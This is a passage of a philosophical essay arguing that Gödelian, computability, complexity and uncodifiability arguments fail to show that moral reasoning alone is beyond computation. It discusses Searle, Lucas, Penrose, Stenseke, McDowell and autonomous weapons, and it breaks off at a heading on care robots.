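Whether simulating something reproduces it depends on what is being simulated. Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, gives the example of a simulated furnace, which will never heat a real house, however accurate it is. Nothing moves in a simulation of the planets, and a simulated heart pumps no blood, though an artificial heart does. Harnad accepts that computers can model almost any physical system. He thinks people forget the difference between the model and the thing only when the thing is a mind, because anyone can detect heat, but only the thinker can detect thinking.

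Harnad's summary of the paper states flatly that computation cannot produce cognition, but his argument supports a weaker claim. He contends that thinking feels like something, and that this feeling may be a physical property, like heat, that a program would lack. He gives no independent evidence that feeling is a physical property.

The philosopher David Chalmers disagrees with Harnad. He proposes that a simulation of something is a real case of it if what is simulated depends only on how a system's parts affect one another, and not on what the parts are made of. He calls properties of this kind organisational invariants. Digestion is not one, because if we replaced the parts of a gut with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, it would eventually stop digesting. Chalmers believes that having a mind is an organisational invariant. He imagines a switch that flips a person between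 a brain and a computer with the same organisation, and argues that the person could never notice a change in experience. Harnad replies that Chalmers has stipulated that the person's behaviour stays the same, so even if all feeling vanished when the switch was flipped, nobody could report it.

A simulated sum seems to differ from a simulated furnace, because it gives a real answer. The blog Conscious Entities illustrates the contrast with a trip to Paris. A simulated flight leaves you where you were, but if a program works out the route, that is the actual route, and it would be odd to call it merely simulated.

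The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add, and that people do the adding by using the machines. Their disagreement with people who say that machines can add is smaller than it looks, because "adding" can mean getting from 2 and 3 to 5 by a reliable procedure, or it can mean understanding that two things and three things make five things. A pocket calculator adds in the first sense. Whether any program could add in the second sense is the same question as in the Chinese Room argument.

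The same distinction applies to moral judgement. The engineer judges that it would be wrong to send a loaded lorry across an unsafe bridge. A program might start from the same facts and reach the same verdict by the same steps. The verdict would then be as real as the route to Paris, and a driver could act on it. It is less clear that the program would believe it. Chalmers thinks belief depends on causal role, so for him a state that plays the role of a moral belief is a moral belief. Searle thinks that a state is the belief that it is raining because of its content, and that no program can provide that content.

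To decide whether a simulated belief is a real belief, we would need to know what makes any state a belief, and ethics does not tell us that. A cognitivist has to apply the same standard to an engineer's belief that a bridge is unsafe as to a moral belief. If neither is a real belief when simulated, the cognitivist can no longer grant that thought is computable.

A cognitivist might say that moral judgement needs feeling, such as concern for the driver, as well as belief. Harnad's argument would then apply to moral judgement, but it would apply at least as directly to an emotion such as fear of a dog.

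### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Searle and Harnad accept that a computer can simulate a brain. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue against this, using a theorem about arithmetic that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931.

Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, which consist of starting assumptions and rules for deriving further statements from them. A formal system is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its denial. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system that can do simple arithmetic, a sentence that means roughly "This system contains no proof of this sentence." If the system contained a proof of that sentence, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore contains no such proof, which means the sentence is true.

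Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued from this as follows:

1. A machine has a definite number of types of operation and of built-in assumptions, so whatever it can produce as true corresponds to what some formal system can prove.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it cannot produce that system's Gödel sentence as true.
3. A human being who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
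4. So no machine can do everything that a human mind can do.

If someone responds by adding the missing sentence to the machine's assumptions, the result is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Turing had pointed out that a person could outdo only one machine at a time this way. Lucas replied that this was enough, because anyone who says the mind is a machine must mean some particular machine.

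Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes an outline of Penrose's version, which starts by supposing that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is sound, so she infers that F is sound, and that it remains sound with the added assumption that she is F. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true. But the enlarged system cannot prove that sentence, so F does not capture all of her reasoning. Penrose concluded that consciousness must arise from quantum processes, and that explaining it might take a revolution in physics.

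The standard reply is that we do not know that our own reasoning is consistent. Gödel's argument establishes only that *if* a system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. A machine can prove that conditional statement about itself, but by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove that it is consistent. If people are machines, the same limit applies to them, so they cannot claim to see that their own Gödel sentence is true.

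Lucas replied to this objection, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, that people do contradict themselves, but by mistake, and that they drop one of the statements when they notice. An inconsistent machine would assert both, and could then prove anything, since in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. That answer is not enough, because our beliefs might contain an inconsistency so deep that we never notice it or draw conclusions from it. Lucas also suggested that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all, but we might have to assume it even if it is false.

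Paul Benacerraf raised a different difficulty. Writing down a machine's Gödel sentence requires understanding how the machine works. If we are extremely complicated machines, we may never understand ourselves well enough to write down our own Gödel sentences.

Stapp's *Is Mental Process Non-Computable?* finds a related gap in a version of Penrose's argument about computations that never stop. For example, a computer searching for a whole number that is not the sum of four squares will never stop, because Lagrange proved that every whole number is such a sum. Suppose that one program, A, contains every method by which people could come to know such things, and that A stops only when the computation it is examining never will. All the computations that take a single whole number as input can be numbered, and for any number n, A can examine whether computation n stops when its input is n. This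 is itself a computation on one number, so it is on the list, say in position k. When computation k has k as its input, A is examining that same computation. If it stopped, it would follow that it never stops. So it never stops, and although we have just worked this out, A will never show it, because A would have to stop to do so.

Stapp objects that Penrose has no right to assume that a single finite rule covers every such problem people can solve. This objection seems weaker than Stapp thinks, because on the simulation premise, a program that simulated a mathematician working on each problem would be such a rule. Stapp's stronger objection is that mathematicians know the rules of the systems they study, but nobody knows the rules that govern a brain's atoms in that way. A superhuman mind that knew those rules could identify the number k, but a human mathematician can conclude only that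 such a number exists. Penrose has not ruled out that a computable brain could reach this weaker conclusion.

If Lucas and Penrose are right, a kind of mathematical insight is beyond computation. Computers could still add, but they couldn't do some of the reasoning that people do about arithmetic, even though arithmetic was the sceptic's safest concession. The argument doesn't single out ethics. Someone could write a moral theory as a formal system with enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply, but the sentence that the theorem yields would be about numbers and proofs, not promises or cruelty.

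Lucas also conceded that a machine could simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and denied only that one machine could simulate every piece. Moral reasoning is such a piece, so by his own account a machine could simulate it, even if that machine failed at some problem in logic.

Lucas came closest to connecting the argument with morality when he argued for free will. Swinburne writes in *John Lucas* that Lucas based his advocacy of human free will on the argument. But that kind of freedom would belong to the whole person and would be involved in choosing a sandwich as much as in keeping a promise.

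### Applying one standard to all five abilities

None of these arguments explains why only moral reasoning would be beyond computation, because each relies on a feature that arithmetic, emotion, thought or language also has. Searle thinks programs cannot produce meaning, but all language and thought have meaning. Feeling, which Harnad compares to heat, is part of emotion. Moral reasoning doesn't even require the insight that interested Lucas and Penrose, since people can reason well about right and wrong without ever having heard of Gödel.

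Someone might redesign the Chinese Room to be only about morality. Suppose the man in the room reads English but has no moral sense. He receives questions about lying to friends and breaking promises, looks them up in a rule book and writes down the right verdicts, but he doesn't see why any of them are right. This isolates something we could call moral understanding. But he could also diagnose patients from a medical handbook, or do long division as a drill, without seeing why the answers are right. People can follow rules without understanding the subject, in morality as elsewhere, but it doesn't follow that no program could have the understanding this man lacks.

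The arguments can still appear to support an exemption for morality if we apply a lenient standard to the other four abilities and a strict one to moral judgement. Someone may say that computers can handle language because they produce the right sentences, but cannot handle morality because they would not really grasp what is wrong with cruelty. Searle and Harnad give no reason to deny that a computer could meet the lenient standard for both, and Searle holds that running a program is not enough to meet the strict standard for either. A cognitivist can consistently apply the strict standard to every ability, but must then withdraw the concession that computers can think and use language.

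## Undecidable and intractable moral problems

The argument from Gödel's theorem concerned what machines can prove. Computer science has related results about what programs can compute, and some writers have used them to argue against moral machines in particular. Some classes of questions are undecidable, meaning no single procedure answers all of them correctly. Others are intractable, meaning a procedure exists but would take too long or need too much memory in large cases. If moral questions had one of these properties and other questions did not, the cognitivist might have found a feature that sets moral reasoning apart.

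### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten stops when it reaches zero, but others, like the search for a number that is not the sum of four squares, run for ever. It would be useful to have a checker that could read any program and its input and report whether the program would stop. Turing proved in 1936 that there can be no such checker:

1. Suppose there is one, called H. Given the text of any program and any input, H always finishes and correctly answers "stops" or "runs for ever".
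2. Use H to write a new program, D. When D receives the text of a program, it asks H what that program would do with its own text as input. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs for ever", D stops.
3. Now give D its own text. If H answers that D will stop, D loops for ever. If H answers that D will run for ever, D stops.
4. Either way H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

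Despite the theorem, we can know that many particular programs stop, including the one that counts down from ten. If a program stops, we can also find that out by running it and waiting. But while a program is still running, there is no general method for telling whether it needs another hour or will never finish.

Only a class of questions can be undecidable. Whether one particular program stops is a yes-or-no question, so either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer, even if we can't tell which. The same is true of any single moral question that has a right answer.

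### The drone and the human shields

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, uses the halting problem to argue that some machines cannot reason morally as people do. Passamonti restates a moral problem as a "constrained algorithmic moral question", roughly one that a program could take as input and answer by choosing an action. In the main example, a military drone has found its target, who is surrounded by human shields, and the drone's program must decide whether to attack.

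Before trusting the drone, we might want to know that its reasoning will end in a decision. Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would check this, and argues that the halting problem makes such a machine impossible. The drone might therefore go on computing and never decide, whereas Passamonti claims that a human operator always decides. The argument covers only "bottom-up" machines, which learn their moral principles from data, and Passamonti concedes that some of the decisions these machines face are computable.

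The halting theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but the drone's designers need a guarantee about only one, and they can write that program so that the guarantee is easy to give. This is often easiest for machines that learn from data. A trained neural network typically does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input, so we know it stops for much the same reason we know the countdown stops. A program that reasons from hand-written rules is more likely to run on, because it may keep deriving new conclusions from old ones. The restriction to bottom-up machines therefore seems to pick out the wrong ones, and in any case the theorem does not depend on where a program's principles came from.

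Even if the drone's reasoning might never end, its designers can give it a time limit. For example, they could have the drone hold its fire if there is no verdict within two seconds. The complete program then always gives an answer, and we can know this without a Moral Checking Machine.

The default answer may be wrong, since the target might go on to kill people. A machine that fell back on its default too often would be a poor moral reasoner. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) similarly argues that we shouldn't call a machine moral if it deliberates so long in almost every serious case that it nearly always does nothing. That seems right, but the requirement is to reason well in the time available, and programs can do that to varying degrees.

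Human operators also probably do not always reach a decision, since people sometimes freeze or delay until it is too late. When an officer does decide in time, it may be partly because fear, tiredness or the target's movement cuts deliberation short, as a time limit would.

If the simulation premise is true, a program could simulate the officer and would reach a decision about as often as she does. The halting theorem applies to this program too, since no checker could determine, for every possible simulated officer and situation, whether the officer will reach a verdict. If that doesn't prevent the real officer from deciding, it doesn't prevent the drone from deciding either. Passamonti could reply that no program can simulate the officer, but that would mean rejecting the simulation premise, and the halting problem gives no reason to reject it.

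### Undecidable questions in arithmetic and ethics

A program that adds two numbers always stops. But a program that looks for positive whole numbers x and y that solve an equation, by trying one pair after another, may never stop. It soon finds x = 3 and y = 2 for x² = 2y² + 1, but it runs forever on x² = 2y², which has no such solution. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no procedure can tell, for every equation of this general kind, whether it has a solution in whole numbers.

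Addition is computable, but no algorithm can determine whether each statement of arithmetic is true or false. Nobody concludes from this that computers can't do arithmetic. The sceptic who granted that they can was granting that they can do the sums and proofs people manage, not that they can settle every arithmetical question.

Moral questions as a class are probably undecidable too, because they can contain arithmetical questions. Suppose Maria promises to give a friend £100 if a certain equation has a solution in whole numbers. If promises like this are binding, she owes the money if and only if there is a solution. A procedure that answered every moral question correctly would have to answer this one for every possible equation, and Matiyasevich's result rules that out. However, the difficulty comes entirely from the equation, since the moral part of the question, whether Maria ought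 to keep her promise, is easy.

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, considers a broader reason for thinking that morality is undecidable. Rice's theorem, which generalises the halting problem, is about properties of what a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has the property. Stenseke suggests that a sceptic could conclude, by analogy, that no moral language can be decidable as long as people disagree about what moral terms mean.

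The analogy is weak. People may disagree about whether "tall" means over 180 or over 185 centimetres, but we can easily check whether someone is tall on either definition. When people disagree about what a word means, it is unclear which question they are asking, but each possible question may still be decidable.

Rice's theorem suggests that no method could determine, for every program, whether it would behave morally. This would limit our ability to certify moral reasoners, but it would not rule out a program that reasons well about morality. People can judge well even though nobody has a method for certifying every possible judge.

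### Choosing a salad and choosing patients

A problem that is decidable may still take too long to solve. Stenseke illustrates this with a salad bar. The quick way to make a salad is to look at each ingredient once and take every one you like. But you may like both pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes and find them disgusting together. To be sure of getting the best salad, you would have to consider every combination. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 combinations, and considering one per second would take about 34 years.

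The number of combinations roughly doubles with each extra ingredient, so faster hardware helps less than one might expect. At a billion combinations a second, 50 ingredients take 13 days. Stenseke's preprint mistakenly gives roughly 37 billion years for 60 ingredients. The correct figure is about 37 years, because there are about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ combinations, which take about 1.15 billion seconds. The argument still holds, since the time does reach tens of billions of years at 90 ingredients.

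Moral choices can have the same structure. Suppose a surgeon has 10 hours and wants to save as many lives as possible. Ann's operation would take 6 hours and raise her chance of survival by 66 percentage points. Ben's and Cara's would take 5 hours each and raise their chances by 50 points each. If the surgeon always chooses the patient who gains most per hour, Ann comes first, with 11 points an hour against 10 for the others. That leaves 4 hours, too few for another operation, so the surgeon saves 0.66 lives on average, when operating on Ben and Cara would have saved one.

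With three patients there are seven combinations to compare. With 60 patients there are as many as for the 60 ingredients, so comparing them all at a billion a second would take a hospital 37 years. If the surgeons had 100 hours and every operation took a whole number of hours, a computer could find the best combination much faster by building a table. For each number of hours from 0 to 100, it would work out the best result achievable with the first patient, then with the first two, and so on. The table would have about 6,000 entries and take a fraction of a second to fill in.

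This method works because the total benefit is the sum of the benefits of each operation. But if one of the patients is the only anaesthetist, or two need the same rare blood, the value of an operation depends on which others take place. In the worst case, the value of each combination of operations is unrelated to the values of its parts, and the only way to be sure of the best choice is to examine every combination.

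Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows with the problem's size. A yes-or-no problem is in the class P if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as the square or cube. It is in the class NP if a proposed solution can be checked that quickly, even if finding one takes much longer. One problem in NP is whether any set of patients would need at most 100 hours in total and yield at least 20 extra survivors on average, since a proposed set can be checked by adding up the figures. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

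Choosing patients is NP-hard even when the benefits add up, but a computer can solve the 100-hour case almost instantly. This is possible because NP-hardness describes how the difficulty of the worst cases grows. If the operating times had to be exact to a billionth of a second, for example, the table used to solve the problem would have around 20 quadrillion entries. So even if a type of moral problem is NP-hard, the cases people actually meet may not be difficult.

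### Consequences, rules and virtues

Stenseke surveyed complexity results for problems that arise under the three main families of moral theory. The easiest problem for consequentialism is choosing the best of several actions when the value of each action's results is already known. The work grows only in proportion to the number of actions. If actions can be combined, the problem is the same as the salad problem. If their order also matters, the number of options grows even faster. Ten actions yield 1,023 combinations but 9,864,100 ordered plans.

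People do not usually know the results of their actions in advance, and working them out is also hard. One common method uses a network that shows how some events change the probability of others. Computing exact probabilities in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, and so is approximating them to a guaranteed accuracy, although the computation can be fast if the events form a simple chain.

Changing circumstances add to the difficulty. Stenseke gives the example of a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where any unwatched child may get into mischief. Finding the best way to divide the babysitters' attention is a version of a problem that is at least as hard as any solvable with memory that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. Computer scientists think such problems are even harder than most in NP. If people can observe only part of their surroundings and must consider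 consequences indefinitely far into the future, finding the best policy is undecidable.

Judging whether a plan is permissible can take less computation under rules than under utilitarianism. Stenseke reports a 2020 study by Felix Lindner and colleagues in which the work for a rule-based test grew only in proportion to the length of the plan, while the utilitarian test was as hard as the kindergarten problem. But Stenseke doubts that rule-based ethics is simpler overall, because someone who follows a rule still has to recognise when it applies, and may also need to know whether it is a good rule.

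He illustrates this with the Golden Rule, that you should treat others as you would like them to treat you. If you consult only your own preferences, you have to compare each possible action with each preference, which is quick. But then a judge should never send anyone to prison, because the judge wouldn't want to go there. If you consult everybody's preferences, then with two actions, five preferences each and eight billion people, there are 80 billion comparisons. A computer can easily make that many, but someone has to find out what eight billion people want. Some theories go further and require rules that would work out best for everyone jointly and that nobody would gain by breaking alone. Finding such rules is NP-hard in general.

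Virtue ethics is about developing a good character, and Stenseke examines one part of this, learning from experience. A result due to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant gives the number of examples a learner needs:

n = (1/ε) × ln(h/δ)

Here h is the number of rules the learner is choosing between, ε is the error rate it will tolerate, δ is the acceptable chance of ending up with a rule that exceeds that error rate, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose someone is learning to recognise courage, one of 1,000 candidate rules is right, and an error rate of 5% is acceptable. About 230 examples are enough for a 99% chance of finding a rule within that error rate. With a million candidates, the number rises only to about 370.

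Finding the rule that fits those examples may be much harder, and for some kinds of rule it is NP-hard too. The learner also has to start with a suitable list of candidate rules. According to the No Free Lunch theorem, no learning method does better than any other on average across all possible worlds. Stenseke infers that a machine can learn morality from examples only if its builders make assumptions about which cases are alike, and that these assumptions need a moral justification. Children presumably also need such assumptions, supplied by their parents or by evolution.

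### Perfect moral machines and limited people

Stenseke concludes from these results that "perfect moral machines are impossible", and that builders should aim for the best results they can get with limited resources. He does not take the results to rule out moral machines. In *How to build nice robots* (2025), he argues that people should develop them with careful attention to the human practices in which they will work.

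A perfect moral machine, in this sense, would find what its moral theory prescribes in every possible case and in reasonable time, which no human does either. Stenseke is cautious about applying the results to people, because nobody knows exactly which problems the brain solves or how. But he proposes the Moral Tractability Thesis, which holds that human moral behaviour, problem-solving and thought must stay within what is computationally tractable.

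The thesis has both descriptive and normative uses. If a psychologist's theory implies that people quickly work out the best of a quintillion combinations, the theory is probably wrong. A moral theory meant to guide action should not require calculations that nobody could complete. A nurse with one minute to choose between 60 patients can't be obliged to compare every possible combination, so a theory meant to guide her has to offer something simpler. Stenseke adds that the thesis could help us decide whether to blame someone, by separating those who acted wrongly from those who faced a problem too hard for them.

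A consequentialist can resist the normative use. As Stenseke notes, Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick offered their principle as a standard for evaluating actions rather than a procedure for choosing them. On that view, there may be a fact about which patients it is best to treat even if nobody could ever discover it. A cognitivist can accept this and may even welcome it, since it fits the idea that moral truths do not depend on our opinions. But it means that some moral truths may be beyond the reach of anyone's moral reasoning, the nurse's as well as a computer's.

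The descriptive use further weakens the case for exempting moral reasoning from computation. If the nurse reaches a verdict within a minute, her brain uses some process that finishes in that time. On the simulation premise, a computer can reproduce that process, perhaps much more slowly, without solving the intractable problem that she avoided.

### Breadth and depth

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, offer a general model of how a reasoner with limited resources has to simplify moral problems. They represent a situation as a network of people or other beings who matter morally, with links between those who affect one another. The *breadth* of a reasoner's picture is the number of individuals or groups it distinguishes plus the number of links between them. Its *depth* is the number of steps into the future that it follows. A reasoner with depth H estimates the value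 of a course of action as

U₀ + γU₁ + γ²U₂ + … + γᴴUₕ

where the last term is for step H. Each U is a measure of how well things are going at that step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The true value, in this model, is the same sum continued for ever.

Greater breadth makes every step more expensive to work out, and greater depth means more steps. In the simplest version of the model, the cost is

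αb + βbHᵖ

where b is breadth, α and β are fixed costs, and p is at least 1. If p is 1 and most of the budget goes on looking ahead, a reasoner who doubles the breadth has to halve the depth. If p is 2, depth falls by about 29%.

Kanwal and colleagues illustrate the effect with an online community of two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. Moderators can sanction the extremists alone, or the connector as well. Sanctions make people less polarised at first but cause resentment, which spreads and fades slowly. The table gives each policy's estimated value, and values closer to zero are better.

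| Steps considered | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead will sanction all three, because this quickly cuts the moderates off from the extremists. One who looks ten steps ahead will foresee the connector's resentment spreading to everyone and sanction only the extremists. Too little breadth leads to the same mistake as looking only two steps ahead, because a moderator who lumps the connector in with the extremists cannot treat them differently, however far ahead the moderator looks.

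The example shows that two people with the same values and the same knowledge of how a community works can disagree because they simplify differently. It doesn't show how common such disagreement is, since the figures come from settings that Kanwal and colleagues chose to illustrate it. Kanwal and colleagues also interpret moral theories as ways of allocating limited computation. On this view, utilitarians consider as many individuals as possible. Contractualists, who ask whether an action could be justified to each person affected, follow the consequences further for fewer people. Virtue ethicists don't look ahead when acting, because they have already worked on forming the right habits.

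They call these descriptions caricatures, but many philosophers would object to more than the lack of detail. The model assumes the right action is the one with the best total consequences. A Kantian who thinks lying is wrong in itself does not regard the rule against lying as a shortcut to the best total. The discounting is also questionable. In the example γ is 0.9, so suffering ten steps from now counts about a third as much as suffering today.

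### The same limits outside morality

The trade-off between breadth and depth doesn't depend on these or any other moral assumptions. If U measured a company's profits or the strength of a chess position, the formulas would be the same, and a planner would still have to choose between considering more possibilities and looking further ahead. Kanwal and colleagues relate their model to the general theory of planning and control, and say the trade-off faces any finite moral agent, "human or artificial".

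Moral reasoning involves undecidable and intractable problems, but so do the other abilities, so these problems don't set it apart. Stenseke's examples of problems like the salad include planning an itinerary, packing a bag and deciding which friends to invite to a party in a small flat. He also discusses models in which words get their meaning as speakers and listeners adjust to one another, and some problems in those models are NP-hard too. Even fear of a dog involves guessing what the dog will do, and predicting events in a complicated world is one of the hard problems on his list.

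As for the third requirement, a computer could by definition solve an intractable problem with enough time and memory. If the brain solved such problems quickly, a computer could still simulate it, though very slowly. An undecidable class of problems would be a better candidate, but only if people could reliably solve every problem in it. They would have to tell, for any equation, whether Maria owes her friend £100.

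## The claim that morality cannot be put into rules

Maria's debt depends on a hard equation, but the moral rule behind it is simply that people ought to keep their promises. Many philosophers doubt that morality as a whole consists of rules like this. They think any finite list of general rules, however long, would give the wrong answer in some situation. This thesis is called uncodifiability. Since a program is a finite set of instructions, uncodifiability looks like a promising explanation of why moral reasoning might be beyond computation.

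### What a kind person knows

The best-known modern defence of the thesis is John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). McDowell, a philosopher influenced by Aristotle, begins with what a kind person knows. Such a person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and acts for that reason. This takes more than being gentle with people's feelings, because the right action sometimes upsets somebody, and a kind person has to recognise when another person's rights matter more than that person's feelings.

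McDowell thinks that no reasonably adult moral outlook can be written down as a set of principles from which, given the facts of a case, we could deduce what to do. However carefully someone drew up the code, there would be cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". This could happen without that person changing their mind, because the code never contained everything they thought.

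McDowell gives the example of missing a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. A rule that ranked friends' troubles above parties would fail when the trouble is trivial, when the friend wants to be alone, or when the party is for someone who needs company even more. We can add these exceptions to the rule, but they will have exceptions too. According to McDowell, the kind person sees which fact matters most on that particular evening.

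Rules applied mechanically can do serious harm. Graff (2024) gives the example of the Dutch tax office, which between 2004 and 2019 falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Most of them had made innocent administrative errors. Several parliamentarians and journalists concluded that officials had relied on checklists and algorithms and had too little freedom to assess individual cases. Graff adds that it is hard to write a general rule for telling a malicious mistake from an innocent one. But officials who followed the checklists went wrong too, so the example counts against crude rules whether a computer or a person applies them.

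McDowell offers little direct argument that morality cannot be put into rules. He thinks this is plain to anyone without the prejudice that a person can reason consistently only by following a rule that someone could state. To remove the prejudice, he borrows an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008, sincerely believing that this is going on in the same way. The numbers up to 1000 did not rule this out, because any finite stretch of a series is compatible with many continuations.

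McDowell accepts that we are right to be confident that people will write 1002, but he denies that this confidence comes from detecting a mental mechanism that already contains all the later steps. In his view, it rests on what Wittgenstein called a shared form of life, which includes people's natural reactions and their sense of what is similar to what. He argues that if even adding 2 depends on this, the fact that moral judgements openly depend on it is no reason to distrust them.

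A utilitarian may remain unconvinced, since utilitarianism offers a single rule for every case, to produce the most happiness. But even if McDowell is right that morality cannot be put into rules, that does not settle whether a computer could make the judgements that no set of rules captures.

### Dancy's rejection of principles

Graff distinguishes uncodifiability from moral particularism, a view most closely associated with the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. Someone who accepts uncodifiability can still give rules a role, as long as people apply them with judgement. Dancy makes the stronger claim that moral reasoning doesn't need principles at all. McDowell inspired many particularists but doesn't usually call himself one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016).

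The main argument for particularism is that the same consideration can count differently in different cases. For example, the fact that a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it on one occasion and a reason to keep quiet on another, and on a third it may not matter. W. D. Ross had held the more moderate view that certain kinds of conduct, such as showing gratitude, always have something in their favour, although other duties may outweigh them. Dancy rejects even these weaker principles.

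Critics asked how anyone could learn the difference between right and wrong if Dancy were correct. They argued that we learn moral concepts from examples, and that the examples must have something in common that a principle could describe. Dancy, one of the most radical opponents of moral principles, replied in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) that learning from examples does not imply this. He also suggested that such learning might be possible in the way it is for artificial neural networks, which are computer programs made up of many simple units whose connections change as the program trains on examples.

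### An argument about autonomous weapons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser drew the opposite conclusion in 2015. They were writing about autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without direct human control. Their argument has two premises:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So no machine can exercise moral judgement.

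They meant this to apply to all future machines as well as present ones. To support the second premise, they cited McDowell and Dancy, as well as philosophers who accept moral principles. John Stuart Mill, for instance, wrote that nobody can frame rules of conduct that need no exceptions. Brad Hooker, who thinks an act is right if the best set of rules allows it, agrees that telling whether a rule applies can take sensitivity and imagination.

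Purves and his colleagues gave less support to the first premise, for which they relied on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence. Dreyfus doubted that a computer could reproduce complex human behaviour by following formal rules, because so much of what people know is tacit and intuitive. Purves and his colleagues applied this to moral deliberation, but Dreyfus's doubt was about complex behaviour in general, so if it is a good reason to exclude moral judgement, it is also a good reason to exclude conversation.

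An obvious objection to the first premise is that someone might copy a human brain without knowing any moral rules. Purves and his colleagues answered in a note that only a small minority are confident that this could produce a mind, and that many philosophers of mind regard certain famous counterexamples as conclusive. They cited Searle, among others. But Searle accepts that a brain could be simulated, so his argument gives no reason to expect that the simulation would reach different moral verdicts. Purves and his colleagues could reply that a verdict without understanding isn't a judgement, but their case would then rest on Searle's argument, and it would no longer matter whether morality can be put into rules.

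The philosopher John Danaher raised two objections to the argument that machine judgement is impossible in principle. One was brain emulation, and the other was machine learning, in which programmers give a machine a method for finding patterns in many sample cases without telling it which moral principles to follow. Danaher acknowledged that machine learning had problems and that brain emulation was in its infancy. But because the argument is about what is possible in principle, pointing out that a technique is immature is not enough to defend the argument.

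### A moral network worked out by hand

A small program illustrates what is wrong with the first premise. The philosopher Guarini trained a neural network to classify short descriptions in which one of two people, Jack or Jill, kills someone or allows someone to die. The descriptions also give motives and consequences. The network has 8 input units, 24 hidden units that do most of the computation, and one output unit. Another 24 units store the latest values of the hidden units, so that earlier phrases can affect how the network processes later ones.

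Suppose a description has five phrases, giving the person who acts, the act, the other person, the motive and the consequence. Assuming the standard wiring for this kind of network, a clerk could work out its verdict as follows:

1. Look up the eight numbers that represent the first phrase.
2. For each hidden unit, take these eight numbers and the 24 stored ones, multiply each by its own fixed weight and add up the results. Put the total through a fixed formula that keeps it within a certain range.
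3. Store the 24 new values and repeat the process with the next phrase.
4. After the fifth phrase, multiply the 24 values by another 24 weights, add up the results and apply the formula again. An answer near 1 means "permissible", and an answer near −1 means "impermissible".

The second step takes 24 × 32 = 768 multiplications per phrase, or 3,840 for five phrases, and the last step adds 24. At ten seconds per multiplication, the clerk would need almost 11 hours. Because the clerk needs no insight, the procedure is computable in the standard sense.

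The clerk would finish with a moral verdict without having come across a moral rule. As Guarini says, the network does use rules, such as the formula in step 2, but these "are not substantive moral rules". A training program, not a person, set the weights by repeatedly comparing the network's answers with the desired ones on 59 cases. Guarini then tested the network on another 267. The network also came to represent some cases as more alike than others, though nobody had specified which cases were similar.

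People can still find partial patterns in what such a network does. Guarini argues that contributory standards are a useful way to describe this network. One such standard is that killing always counts against an action, although how much it counts may vary and self-defence may outweigh it. We can't work out a verdict from this standard without the network's weights, because the standard doesn't specify how much killing counts in a given case.

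Guarini's earlier paper *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* uses the idea of a surveyable standard, one of limited length and complexity. This idea helps clarify the argument about autonomous weapons, in which "codifiable" can mean two things. It can mean that someone could state surveyable moral rules that settle every case, or that some finite procedure produces the verdicts, whether or not anyone can express that procedure as moral rules. McDowell and Dancy deny that morality is codifiable in the first sense, but a machine needs it to be codifiable only in the second. So whichever sense the argument uses throughout, at least one of its premises lacks support.

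The second premise seems hard to defend in the sense that the argument needs. Promises like Maria's probably rule out a finite procedure that answers every moral question correctly, but people cannot answer all those questions either. The judgements people do make come from their brains, and if the simulation premise is true, a finite procedure can reproduce them. This includes the reaction McDowell uses as his test. If applying a code mechanically would strike a particular woman as wrong, it would strike a faithful simulation of her as wrong too, or at least the simulation would reject the code's verdict when she would.

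McDowell's argument leaves room for this. He allows that a scientist might discover a physiological mechanism in the pupil and use it to predict that the pupil will not write 1004. He objects to treating such a mechanism as an account of what it is to understand the rule. He imagines someone who correctly writes 1002, 1004 and so on, but who feels that mere habit has taken over from reason. Knowing what produces the numbers does not settle whether the person is following the rule, but it may be enough to reproduce the numbers.

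Philosophers on both sides of the dispute over moral principles generally agree that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this seems to guarantee that there are true generalisations linking non-moral descriptions to moral verdicts. Nobody counts these as moral principles, because they would be enormously long, full of irrelevant detail and useless for explaining anything. Someone can therefore deny that there are moral principles and still think that the non-moral facts fix the verdicts. The verdicts might still not be computable, since the list of descriptions might be endless and have no pattern that a finite program could use.

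### The care robot

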